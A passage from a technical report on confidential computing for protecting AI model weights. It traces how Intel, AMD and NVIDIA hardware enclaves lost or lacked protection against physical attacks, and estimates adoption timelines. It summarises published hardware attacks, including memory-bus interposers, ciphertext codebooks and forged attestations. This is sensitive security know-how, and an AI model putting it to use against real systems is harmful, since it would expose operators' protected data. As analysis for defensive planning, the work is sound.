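A server's memory sits on removable modules outside the processor, so data crosses exposed wiring whenever the processor reads or writes it. Someone who reaches that wiring can copy the memory once, watch its contents change over time, or alter them. Current TEEs protect well only against a single copy. In a technical paper on its processors, Intel (2026) rates how well protected memory stays secret under physical attack as "partial", because the encryption works only if the attacker sees each piece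 of ciphertext once. A thief who pulls the modules from a machine that has just lost power gets nothing useful. But Intel offers no protection against an attacker who puts old data back, and its standard mode offers none against other alterations.

The first version of Intel's SGX detected tampering with its memory, but Intel later removed this protection. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) states that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, which is wrong about that first version.

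### How SGX lost its replay protection

The first SGX processors used counters to detect tampering with enclave data in memory. Whenever the processor wrote a piece of data to memory, it increased a counter for that piece and used the counter in the encryption and in a check value. If an attacker put back an old copy, the counter no longer matched. The chip had no room for all the counters, so most of them were in ordinary memory, where an attacker could put back old ones too. The processor therefore used a structure called an integrity tree, in which each group of counters was protected by another counter, and so on up to a few at the top that never left the chip.

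Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can protect by eight. But the counters take up memory too, and the processor may have to fetch one from every level before it can verify a piece of data.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021) explains why Intel stopped using the tree on servers. Customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, and cloud companies wanted enclaves on servers with several processors. An earlier generation of Intel's Xeon servers had only 256 megabytes of enclave memory, and reaching 512 gigabytes would have required four more levels in the tree. For the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips, which don't use the tree, Intel gives a limit of 512 gigabytes per processor, about 2,000 times as much.

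The tree had also stopped hostile software from reaching enclave memory through a second address, so Intel had to replace that protection. The processor marks enclave data using one of the spare bits that server memory has for correcting errors, and firmware checks at startup that no two enclave addresses lead to the same place. With these additions, Johnson and colleagues rate the server version as equal to the original against software attacks. They concede that it no longer detects memory altered or replayed by hardware attacks.

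This was a reasonable trade for cloud companies, which have guards and whose customers could do little with 256 megabytes of protected memory. A leading AI model would not have fit in it. But SGX on servers in 2021 had weaker physical protection than SGX on PCs in 2015, so a security feature may be removed even after it has reached customers.

Nobody has brought the old replay protection back at the new scale. *SecScale* (2024) presents a research design that lets the processor use data before checking it, and reports that no earlier proposal had offered replay protection for large enclaves with only a modest slowdown. Newer Intel processors have an optional mode that stores a short check value with each piece of data. This mode detects altered data but accepts an old copy if its old check value comes with it.

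Intel kept full protection, including against replay, on the links between processors in the same server. Links are easier to protect than memory because the two ends only have to count their messages, whereas protecting memory requires a record for every piece of data. This is mildly encouraging for the encrypted interconnects in the SL5 draft.

### A codebook for memory

Removing the counters also left Intel's server TEEs with deterministic encryption, the weakness that CipherLeaks exploited in SEV. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the value:

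ciphertext = E(key, address, value)

The older SGX design also included the write counter:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, value)

Suppose a program stores either 0 or 1 at one address and updates it four times. The ciphertexts below are made up.

| Write | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | K9 | K9 |
| 2 | 1 | T2 | R5 |
| 3 | 0 | K9 | W1 |
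| 4 | 1 | T2 | B8 |

In the deterministic column, somebody watching the wires can tell without the key that the first and third values are equal. If they also know that this program always starts with 0, they can read every later value at that address. An attacker who can alter the memory could put K9 back after the fourth write, and the processor would decrypt it to 0 without detecting the change. In the last column, no ciphertext repeats, and the processor would reject an old one because its counter is out of date.

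Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, and a block of 16 random bytes has far too many possible values to list, so the danger comes from data with few possible values. For example, cryptographic software often works through a long key a few bits at a time, and each step may leave one of a small number of values in memory. Model weights are probably harder to read this way, since 16 bytes hold eight weights at the common size of 16 bits. An attacker would more likely go after the key that decrypts the weights, or the key that signs attestations.

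Intel suggests that developers mix random values into sensitive data. If they do this only once, it just makes the attacker's codebook longer. Doing it on every write helps more, but it takes extra memory and the developer has to know which data needs it.

### Five attacks in 20 months

The attack on memory wiring in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used equipment that cost around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed a specialised laboratory. Researchers have since carried out similar attacks for much less.

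| Attack | Published | Equipment | Products affected | What the attacker gained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP, third and fourth generations of EPYC | Replay of encrypted memory; false attestations | Firmware, before publication |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory | None |
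| WireTap | September 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX attestation key | None |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeons; AMD SEV-SNP on fifth-generation EPYC | Intel attestation key; secrets from enclaves and VMs | None |
| Attack on AMD's security processor | August 2026 | Not stated | AMD SEV-SNP, third to fifth generations of EPYC | Possible control of the security processor | Firmware, before publication |

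BadRAM made a memory module report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same memory and an attacker could get around SNP's page-ownership checks. It did much less damage to Intel's TEEs, where, according to heise online's *BadRAM*, it revealed patterns in what a protected program wrote but not the data itself.

AMD finished sending the firmware fix to server makers on October 1, 2024, ten weeks before publication, according to its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. The firmware checks for duplicate addresses at start-up and records the result in the attestation, so a remote customer can tell whether a machine has the fix. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed the fix works.

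BadRAM counts as a break of SNP, although most descriptions call it a physical attack. AMD acknowledged that if the memory module's settings aren't locked, an attacker who controls the operating system could carry it out without touching the machine. SNP's threat model includes that attacker.

Some of the same researchers then got around the repair with Battering RAM. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It can behave normally while the server starts, then create duplicate addresses once the firmware has finished checking for them. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, said that limited physical access to the motherboard was enough for the attack. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded signals on the wiring and used them to build a codebook.

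Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, the older of the two kinds of memory in current servers. A few weeks later, on October 28, 2025, TEE.fail showed that cheap equipment could also attack DDR5, despite its higher speed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted the key that certifies a server's attestations from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy. With that key, they could sign a false attestation for any software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

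The researchers also took secrets directly from running programs, so better protection for that key would not have been enough. They obtained the master key of Secret Network, the blockchain whose seed an earlier team had extracted through ÆPIC Leak, from one of its enclaves without using the stolen attestation key. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a protected VM even though ciphertext hiding was on, because that feature does not stop an attacker from reading the wires.

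TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for a burglar but not for the server's owner, who already controls the kernel.

### What the vendors repair

Intel and AMD have not fixed TEE.fail because they consider it out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) cites the company's own SNP paper for this exclusion. Existing chips cannot be fully repaired because, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel told them that no microcode update can change the part of the processor that encrypts memory.

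AMD has still released fixes for attacks it excludes when firmware could help. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and could let the attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD called it out of scope but released fixes, the first of them nine months before publication. So "out of scope" seems to mean that customers have no right to expect a fix, and in practice they have gone without one when it would have required a new chip.

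In fairness to the vendors, they had published these limits. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the encryption on servers can't protect against somebody who watches the data change, which closely describes TEE.fail. But Intel says in a white paper that TDX strengthens the defence against limited forms of physical attack, such as capturing, modifying and aliasing memory contents, and excludes only physical replay from this protection. A customer who read that paper alone would have expected more than TDX delivers. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Wombatech complains more broadly of exaggerated promises from companies that sell or use TEEs.

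### A GPU attestation from another computer

TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, without extracting any key from a GPU. Chuang, Seto and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own computer. They tested this on applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. Two of these applications, including a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running with no protection.

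The attack worked because a GPU's attestation shows only that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere. The customer relies on software in the CPU's TEE to confirm that the GPU belongs to the same server. An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation doesn't have to run that software. An AI company could therefore find both signatures valid and send the key to its weights to a machine that keeps the weights in memory the attacker can read.

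The weakness extends beyond attestation. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, memory isolation and code verification also depend on the CPU's TEE. An accelerator that controlled both itself, as the SL5 draft requires, would not depend on the CPU for them. It would still need its own physical protection, since current GPUs leave their memory unencrypted.

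### Can guards make up the difference?

The argument that today's TEEs fall short of SL5 is short:

1. An attacker of the kind SL5 is meant to stop can get physical access to a machine that holds the weights.
2. The TEEs now in use on servers do not resist an attacker with physical access.
3. Therefore, these TEEs do not meet SL5 on their own.

The evidence for the second premise is about as good as public evidence gets. University researchers broke the newest Intel and AMD servers with hobbyist equipment, and both companies agree that their products don't cover such attacks. These cheap attacks prove that the method works on current machines, though the fall in price matters little because a state could always have afforded $170,000.

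The first premise is easier to dispute. Thiergart and colleagues include physical intrusion, insiders and supply-chain tampering among the attacks SL5 must withstand, but they propose strong defences against all of them. The machines would stand in windowless rooms behind interlocking doors. Only staff who had passed the strictest of five levels of vetting could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Staff would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Shielded racks would block radio signals that might reveal what the machines are computing, but they wouldn't stop somebody with a key to the rack.

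Measures like these would make an attack such as TEE.fail much harder. Schneier quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15. The standard behind the draft's guarded rooms requires a response to alarms within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open and 15 minutes if it is locked away. A lone intruder who had to find the right server, open it and attach the equipment would probably run out of time. Insiders with a reason to be there would not set off the alarm, nor would a supplier who delivers a server with an implant already inside, so defending against them depends on vetting and inspection.

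Chuang, Seto and colleagues recommend that customers check where a machine is, or accept only processors from an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops the first idea, with a way to show that a confidential VM is running in a known data centre. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation vouches for its own machines. An approved list would help an AI company more than it would help a blockchain that anyone can join. The company knows which servers it uses, so it can reject an attestation forged with a key from any other machine. An attacker would then have to reach one of the listed machines.

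On a rented server, though, the guards work for the operator, whom the AI company did not want to trust. The company can avoid this by running its own building, as long as it can trust its staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and whether a company's certification of its own facility would mean much.

If a TEE works only while guards keep everyone away from the memory, the company can't count the guards and the TEE as two layers against a physical attacker. The TEE fails RAND's test of independence, because an attacker who gets past the guards can defeat it as well. The company may still find the TEE useful against remote attackers.

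RAND never expected a single product to provide SL5, and today's TEEs could be part of a system that does. But they still don't count as a separate layer of protection against physical attack. Someone would have to build different hardware for that. *TEE Anchor* judges it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust fix in the processor. The SL5 draft asks for tamper protection as well as the guarded room, but leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation.

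## Building on earlier parts in confidential GPUs

A model's weights have to be in GPU memory while it runs, and a TEE in the CPU does not protect that memory. Confidential computing on GPUs extends the protection to it. NVIDIA was selling GPUs with the necessary circuits by late 2022, only four years after researchers proposed the idea, largely because it could reuse existing parts. Those parts include AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, so an attack on either can also expose the GPU's data.

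### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose the AI company's rented server has an H100, the first GPU with a confidential mode. Before the company sends anything, the operator switches the GPU to this mode and restarts it. The GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, then closes most of the routes by which the host normally reaches its memory and settings.

Next, the operator starts a VM protected by SEV-SNP or TDX and assigns the GPU to it. NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside this VM. The driver and the GPU create a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which is safe even if somebody is listening. They then use the secret to derive a separate key for each kind of traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 keys on an H100 for bulk copying alone.

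*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) places the GPU's attestation after this exchange. Each H100 has an identity key that NVIDIA burned into its fuses. The GPU derives a second key from a fused secret and the fingerprints of its firmware, and uses that key to sign a report with up to 64 measurements. Software in the VM checks the signature, checks with NVIDIA's servers that the certificate is still valid, and compares the measurements with a list that NVIDIA publishes. The driver accepts no work until this software, or the customer, marks the GPU as ready.

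The company can now check the VM's own attestation and send the VM the key to decrypt the weights. The VM decrypts them, but the GPU can't fetch them directly because the CPU's TEE keeps all devices out of the VM's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The operator can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. The driver and the GPU both count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so an old message fails if someone resends it.

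Inside the GPU the weights are unencrypted, and the compute cores read them at full speed. The model's answers return to the VM by the same encrypted route. When the VM shuts down, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory.

### From film playback to the H100

Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed the first academic design, *Graviton*, which changed the part of a GPU that accepts commands so that it would protect a customer's program from the host. They tested the design on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs, with software imitating the missing hardware, and measured a slowdown of 17% to 33%, mostly from encrypting traffic to and from the GPU. A few months later, *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) described HIX, which changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU instead. HIX did not defend against hardware attacks on that connection or on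 the GPU's memory.

Neither design became a product as it stood. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) criticised the early proposals for ignoring side channels and demonstrated a side-channel attack. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) objected that many of the proposals needed hardware changes with "a long lead time", and presented a software-only TEE for GPUs.

NVIDIA's engineers started from a feature for playing films. Hollywood studios want decoded video kept away from the PC's owner, so NVIDIA's GPUs could already set aside a region of memory that only the display circuits could read. The engineers wondered whether a similar region could protect other data. On Ampere, the generation before the H100, they built a partial version using new firmware alone, and Microsoft let selected Azure customers try it. It could keep data secret, but it couldn't hide the customer's code or detect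 tampering with the code or data.

The H100 team asked for new circuits late in the chip's development and got them. NVIDIA says Ampere and the generation before it had also contributed encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against deliberately induced faults. The H100 added measured boot and an on-chip root of trust. AMD or Intel supplied the virtual machine, its encrypted memory and its attestation.

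NVIDIA announced Hopper, the H100's generation, in March 2022. The chip reached the market late that year, but according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, software support for confidential computing arrived only in July 2023, as an early-access release. NVIDIA spent the following months improving its speed and hardening the driver, and declared it generally available for single GPUs on April 25, 2024. Microsoft's Azure offered it to customers later that year, and Google's cloud also offered it by September 2025. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) described NVIDIA's TEE as the only one for accelerators entering the market on a large scale.

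For about a year and a half, customers owned chips with circuits they couldn't use in production. This wait was shorter than the one standard Linux users had for SNP, but it made up most of the time between NVIDIA's announcement and general availability.

### Joining the GPUs together

A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so protecting only one GPU is not much use to an AI company. The GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, but Hopper GPUs such as the H100 have no hardware for encrypting that data. NVIDIA later released a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU. Anyone who can tap the links between GPUs can still read the traffic on them.

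Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption circuits in NVLink. According to an NVIDIA answer in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encrypted link is nearly as fast as the unencrypted one. The feature again became available later than the chip. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed encrypted links for up to eight Blackwell GPUs among the modes that NVIDIA "currently supports", but in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one GPU per VM and called the limit temporary. A customer in the forum thread later confirmed that a server with eight B200s was working with encrypted links, and NVIDIA's 2026 *Release Notes* for its confidential containers include that configuration.

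Traffic between servers is a separate problem. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, but the 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing. A company spreading one model over several servers therefore has to send the data through the CPU or give up the protection.

Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, is meant to remove the eight-GPU limit. It is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among them. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the CPUs have a confidential computing feature that allows a single TEE to cover the whole rack.

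NVIDIA began delivering Vera Rubin racks to paying customers in August 2026, with Microsoft among the first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. A month earlier, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) described a rack running OpenAI's workloads in NVIDIA's laboratory. Neither article mentions confidential mode.

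Customers seem to have Rubin hardware, but it is much less clear whether anyone uses its confidential mode in production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, as it stood in December 2026, lists Rubin as supported and names several customers for confidential computing, but none of them on Rubin. Rubin racks are also missing from the list of supported systems for confidential containers. Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell to protect model weights on customers' own premises, and Apple plans to use NVIDIA's GPUs for some of its private cloud service. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" version, in which an AI lab controls all the software on a dedicated machine and doesn't have to trust whoever owns the building.

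Other accelerators are less useful for comparison. According to VentureBeat, AMD prioritized open standards for the connections in its Helios rack, while NVIDIA built confidential computing into each component of its own rack. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and mostly rent them out through their own clouds. The same company therefore makes the chip and operates the server, and an attestation signed with the operator's own root of trust can't protect a customer from the operator.

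### What the protection costs in speed

The H100 computes on unencrypted data in unencrypted memory, so confidential mode barely slows its calculations. *Confidential LLM Inference* attributes most of the slowdown to moving data between the CPU and GPU, and to an extra delay each time the CPU starts an operation on the GPU.

On early H100 systems, the CPU could encrypt only about 4 gigabytes per second. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with some 30 billion weights, takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so loading it at that rate would take 15 seconds. That delay matters little if the server then runs the model all day, but it recurs with every swap if the server keeps switching models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found slower swaps and lower throughput in confidential mode when several language models took turns on one H100, handling requests in batches.

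NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but that is the best case, and operators need to know about ordinary performance. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tests Qwen3-30B-A3B and the smaller Mistral-7B under rising numbers of simultaneous requests to work out how much spare capacity to reserve. Both models fit on one GPU, so the results are weak evidence of how a model that needs dozens would perform, because traffic between GPUs matters more there.

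Two changes in Blackwell should reduce the slowdown from confidential mode. It encrypts traffic between GPUs in hardware, and with a compatible CPU it can also encrypt traffic to the host in hardware, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described hardware encryption to the host as a future option. For an AI company that mostly serves a few large models, speed is probably no longer a good reason to leave confidential mode off.

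### What outsiders could check

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its design but few specifications, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, spent much of their analysis working out how the system fits together. They watched the open parts of NVIDIA's software and compared what they saw with the company's patents. They tested an H100 attached to an AMD server with SNP.

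Much of what Gu and colleagues found was reassuring. They read every address in the GPU's 16-megabyte block of control registers, about 4.2 million reads, as a hostile host might. About 8% of the reads returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042, or 0.02%, did in confidential mode. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of those registers do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain them.

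Gu and colleagues also traced six routes by which data moves between the VM and the GPU. On several of them, NVIDIA encrypts the content but leaves some of the surrounding information readable, such as which item in a queue comes next, so the host can follow some of what the driver is doing. On one route the host might also be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands, and on another the time a transfer takes may reveal its size. These are real gaps, because NVIDIA promises integrity as well as secrecy. But the researchers did not show that anyone could read protected data this way, so their findings don't count as a break.

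The sixth route is CUDA, which carries the customer's programs and data, including model weights. The researchers marked both its secrecy and its integrity as unknown because the software is closed, and they could only reason about how it should work. Even after the most thorough independent study of the H100's confidential mode, an AI company still has to rely on NVIDIA's claims about the security of this route.

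### Breaks that came with the CPU

The confidential VM holds the weights before they reach the GPU, and it can fully configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. A confidential GPU is therefore no safer than the CPU that protects the VM, however well NVIDIA built the GPU.

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs inherited security problems from the AMD processors they were paired with. CacheWarp broke SNP's integrity in November 2023, four months after NVIDIA's early-access release and five months before general availability. At general availability, NVIDIA supported the third and fourth generations of AMD's EPYC processors, the same two that BadRAM affected in December 2024. AMD had repairs for both attacks. But NVIDIA still listed the third generation in 2026, when the theft of that generation's signing seed left customers unable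 to verify AMD's repairs. In its white paper, NVIDIA accepts AMD processors with plain SEV and recommends SNP but does not require it.

Intel and AMD had excluded physical attacks like TEE.fail from their threat models, but NVIDIA had not. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as one of NVIDIA's main goals, and explain it as ensuring that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". Two months after they published this, TEE.fail used an interposer on DDR memory to cause such a leak. NVIDIA had promised protection that depended on the CPU makers, who had never promised it themselves. Under the rule that a vendor's published threat model decides what counts as a break, TEE.fail is a break of NVIDIA's confidential computing, and it has no fix.

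There is a good argument that NVIDIA was still right to build on other companies' TEEs, because it got their fixes as well as their flaws. The H100 came out after AMD had added encrypted registers and memory integrity, so its customers avoided the problems of SEV's first four years. A CPU TEE of NVIDIA's own would have taken longer and would probably have had flaws too. Reuse was also only part of the reason NVIDIA moved quickly. By 2022 AI companies were spending heavily on GPUs, Microsoft was already testing confidential GPU computing with its customers, and NVIDIA had a new generation of chips coming anyway. Intel had no comparable demand for SGX in 2015.

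Still, reuse must explain a good part of it. Engineers who asked for circuits late in a chip's development could have succeeded only if most of the work was already done, and much of it was. The drawback is that NVIDIA can't fix flaws in the CPU's half of the product, and its customers have to follow two sets of security bulletins and wait for two sets of updates.

Vera changes this arrangement, since NVIDIA now makes both the CPU and the GPU, and attacks specific to Intel or AMD processors won't carry over. But Vera's TEE is also new and has almost no history of attack. The first clear break came 36 months after the first chips for SGX and 32 months after for SNP, so a lack of breaks in Vera before about 2029 would be very little evidence that it is secure.

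### How far short of SL5

Besides depending on the CPU's TEE, NVIDIA's GPUs keep the weights unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips inside the same sealed package as the processor. NVIDIA reasons that an interposer can't be fitted there. Gu and colleagues agree that reaching the HBM would mean opening the package, with a high chance of destroying the chip. This makes the GPU's unencrypted memory harder for a hobbyist to tap than the CPU's encrypted memory. But a state can buy a hundred GPUs to practise on, and if it succeeds, it gets the unencrypted weights.

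*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell encrypts its HBM, but NVIDIA's white paper and release notes don't mention HBM encryption for the B200. They describe memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. NVIDIA evidently can encrypt a GPU's memory and does so where the wiring between the GPU and its memory is exposed.

The threat models for Hopper and Blackwell explicitly exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Thiergart and colleagues note that current accelerators also have no defence against an attacker who combines approved operations.

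*Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's Ascend 910A AI accelerator, starts from a different assumption, that the CPU is hostile. The accelerator blocks the host from accessing its memory and decrypts the model and data only after they arrive. BadRAM or a forged TDX attestation would not help an attacker here, because the CPU never holds the weights in readable form.

| | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Ascend-CC |
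|---|---|---|
| Must the customer trust the CPU? | Yes, through SEV-SNP or TDX | No |
| What shuts the host out of accelerator memory | The GPU, set up by software in the CPU's TEE | The accelerator |
| Check on the order of operations | None | In firmware |
| Status | On sale | Research prototype |

The researchers built Ascend-CC on an existing chip, ran current generative AI models on it and judged it practical. This suggests that a manufacturer could remove the CPU from the trusted parts without designing an accelerator from scratch. But a prototype doesn't have to support customers' existing programs, whereas NVIDIA promises that such programs will run unchanged. Few people have tried to break Ascend-CC's security, either.

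### Lead times and open milestones

The table gives one count from Graviton, the first academic design for a confidential GPU, and another from NVIDIA's announcement of Hopper. Starting from XOM in 2000 would add 18 years to the first count, but XOM was designed to protect programs on a CPU.

| Milestone | Date | Years since Graviton (October 2018) | Years since Hopper announcement (March 2022) |
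|---|---|---|---|
| First silicon | Late 2022 | 4 | Under 1 |
| Early access | July 2023 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| General availability from NVIDIA | April 2024 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| General availability in a public cloud | Later in 2024 | About 6 | 2 to 3 |
| First break inherited from a CPU | December 2024 at the latest | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| First break of NVIDIA's own stated goals | October 2025 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Default use | Not reached | Over 8 | Over 4.5 |
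| Dependable against the vendor's attacker | Not reached | Over 8 | Over 4.5 |
| Dependable against a state with physical access | Not reached | Over 8 | Over 4.5 |

Confidential computing is still some way from being the default on GPUs, since an ordinary H100 runs with confidential mode switched off. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. An industry group that promotes the technology helped run the survey. The survey covered CPUs as well as GPUs, so the share for GPUs alone may well be lower.

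A confidential GPU can't count as dependable before the CPU it works with does. SNP can't pass the two-year test before December 2028, so a GPU paired with an AMD processor can't either, and that would be ten years after Graviton. This date leaves out attacks that use interposers. If NVIDIA's stated goal of resisting them counts, servers vulnerable to TEE.fail will never qualify, and the two years can't begin until customers have new CPUs.

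## Turning four histories into a base rate

In all four histories, customers could buy a chip within about two years of the vendor's proposal. The later milestones took far longer, and no technology has reached the last one.

| Milestone | TPM | Intel SGX | AMD SEV | Confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First academic idea | By 1994 | 2000 | 2000 | October 2018 |
| Vendor proposal or specification | January 2001 | 2013 | April 2016 | March 2022 |
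| First silicon | 2002 | 2015 | June 2017 (SNP: March 2021) | Late 2022 |
| General availability | January 2007 | 2015 on PCs, 2020 in the cloud | April 2018 (SNP: April 2024 at the latest) | April 2024 |
| Default use | July 2016 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| First break | August 2007 | August 2018 | 2018 | October 2025 |
| First attack outside the vendor's threat model | 2024 at the latest | Before 2018 | 2025 at the latest | No date established |
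| Dependable against the vendor's attacker | 2020 against malicious software, not reached against theft | 2025 at the earliest | December 2028 at the earliest | December 2028 at the earliest with AMD processors |
| Dependable against a state with physical access | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Some of these dates depend on which event or version we count. IBM sold the first PC with a TPM in 2002, but Windows had no disk encryption that used the chip until 2007, so the table gives 2007 for general availability. For SEV, the main dates are for the first version, and the dates in brackets are for SNP, which added memory integrity. A break in AMD's processors had also affected NVIDIA's GPUs by December 2024, but the table gives October 2025, when researchers first defeated a protection that NVIDIA itself had promised.

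### Fast chips, slow adoption

These are the lead times in years, counted from the vendor's proposal to the end of 2026 where a technology has not reached the milestone:

| Proposal to | TPM | SGX | SEV | GPUs | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First silicon | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | Under 1 | 1.1 | Under 1 to 2 |
| General availability | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Default use | 15.5 | Over 13 | Over 10 | Over 4 | At least about 12 | Over 4 to at least 15.5 |
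| First break | 6.6 | 5 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2 to 6.6 |

The TPM took one year to reach its first chip and another 14 to become the default. SGX, SEV and confidential GPUs are still not the default, 4 to 11 years after their first chips.

The year or so before the first silicon, like AMD's 14 months from paper to chip, mostly reflects when a company chooses to publish. That year has not started for an accelerator that nobody has announced, such as one that meets the SL5 draft.

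The median time to general availability is still two years if the TPM counts as available from 2002. It rises to about four if SEV counts as available only once it had memory integrity, which took up to eight years from AMD's first proposal. Customers who rent their machines also waited longer than the table shows, since SGX took seven years to reach Microsoft's cloud.

By these dates, the first break in every case came no more than about three years after general availability. An AI company that adopts a new TEE as soon as it can should therefore expect to be using it when researchers first break it.

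### How long do such projects usually take?

Using past cases in this way is called reference class forecasting. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about a project from base-rate data, meaning how similar projects turned out. They argued that people rely mostly on the details of their own project, even when they have few, and so underestimate how long it will take, an error they called the planning fallacy. For example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high.

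Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, recommends a method in which the forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in that distribution. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Flyvbjerg illustrates this with a story about Daniel Kahneman, who was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

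The expert knew about the teams that gave up. All four technologies here reached customers, so their histories include no such teams, and the medians apply only to projects that reach customers.

Four cases are also a very small sample. If a fifth technology comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to hold any rank from fastest to slowest among the five. It has a one in five chance of being the fastest and the same chance of being the slowest, so it would fall outside the ranges in the table 40% of the time.

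Kahneman and Tversky gave the time a novel product takes to reach the market as an example of something hard to forecast this way, because past products differ so much from one another. Flyvbjerg concedes the same about unfamiliar technologies. Broadening the reference class adds cases but tends to make them less like the new project. Confidential GPUs alone resemble it closely but provide only one case, while computer technology as a whole provides many that may have little in common with a chip that has to resist a foreign intelligence service.

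### Cases that have not finished

Confidential GPUs have gone more than four years without becoming the default, so their lead time is longer than four years by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such a case censored. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* gives the example of a laboratory that tests a batch of parts for a fixed number of hours. The testers know exactly when some parts failed, but only that the rest lasted until the test ended.

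Leaving out unfinished projects makes a forecast too optimistic, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting them as finished today is also too optimistic, but it gives a minimum. The TPM took 15.5 years to reach default use, and the other three technologies have gone more than 13, 10 and 4 years without reaching it. Those three times can only grow, so the median will be at least about 12 years.

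Even counting SGX as censored may be too generous, because a censored case could still reach the milestone. SGX failed to become the default on PCs, and it won't do so later, because Intel began removing it from its consumer processors in 2021.

### A calculation with no successes

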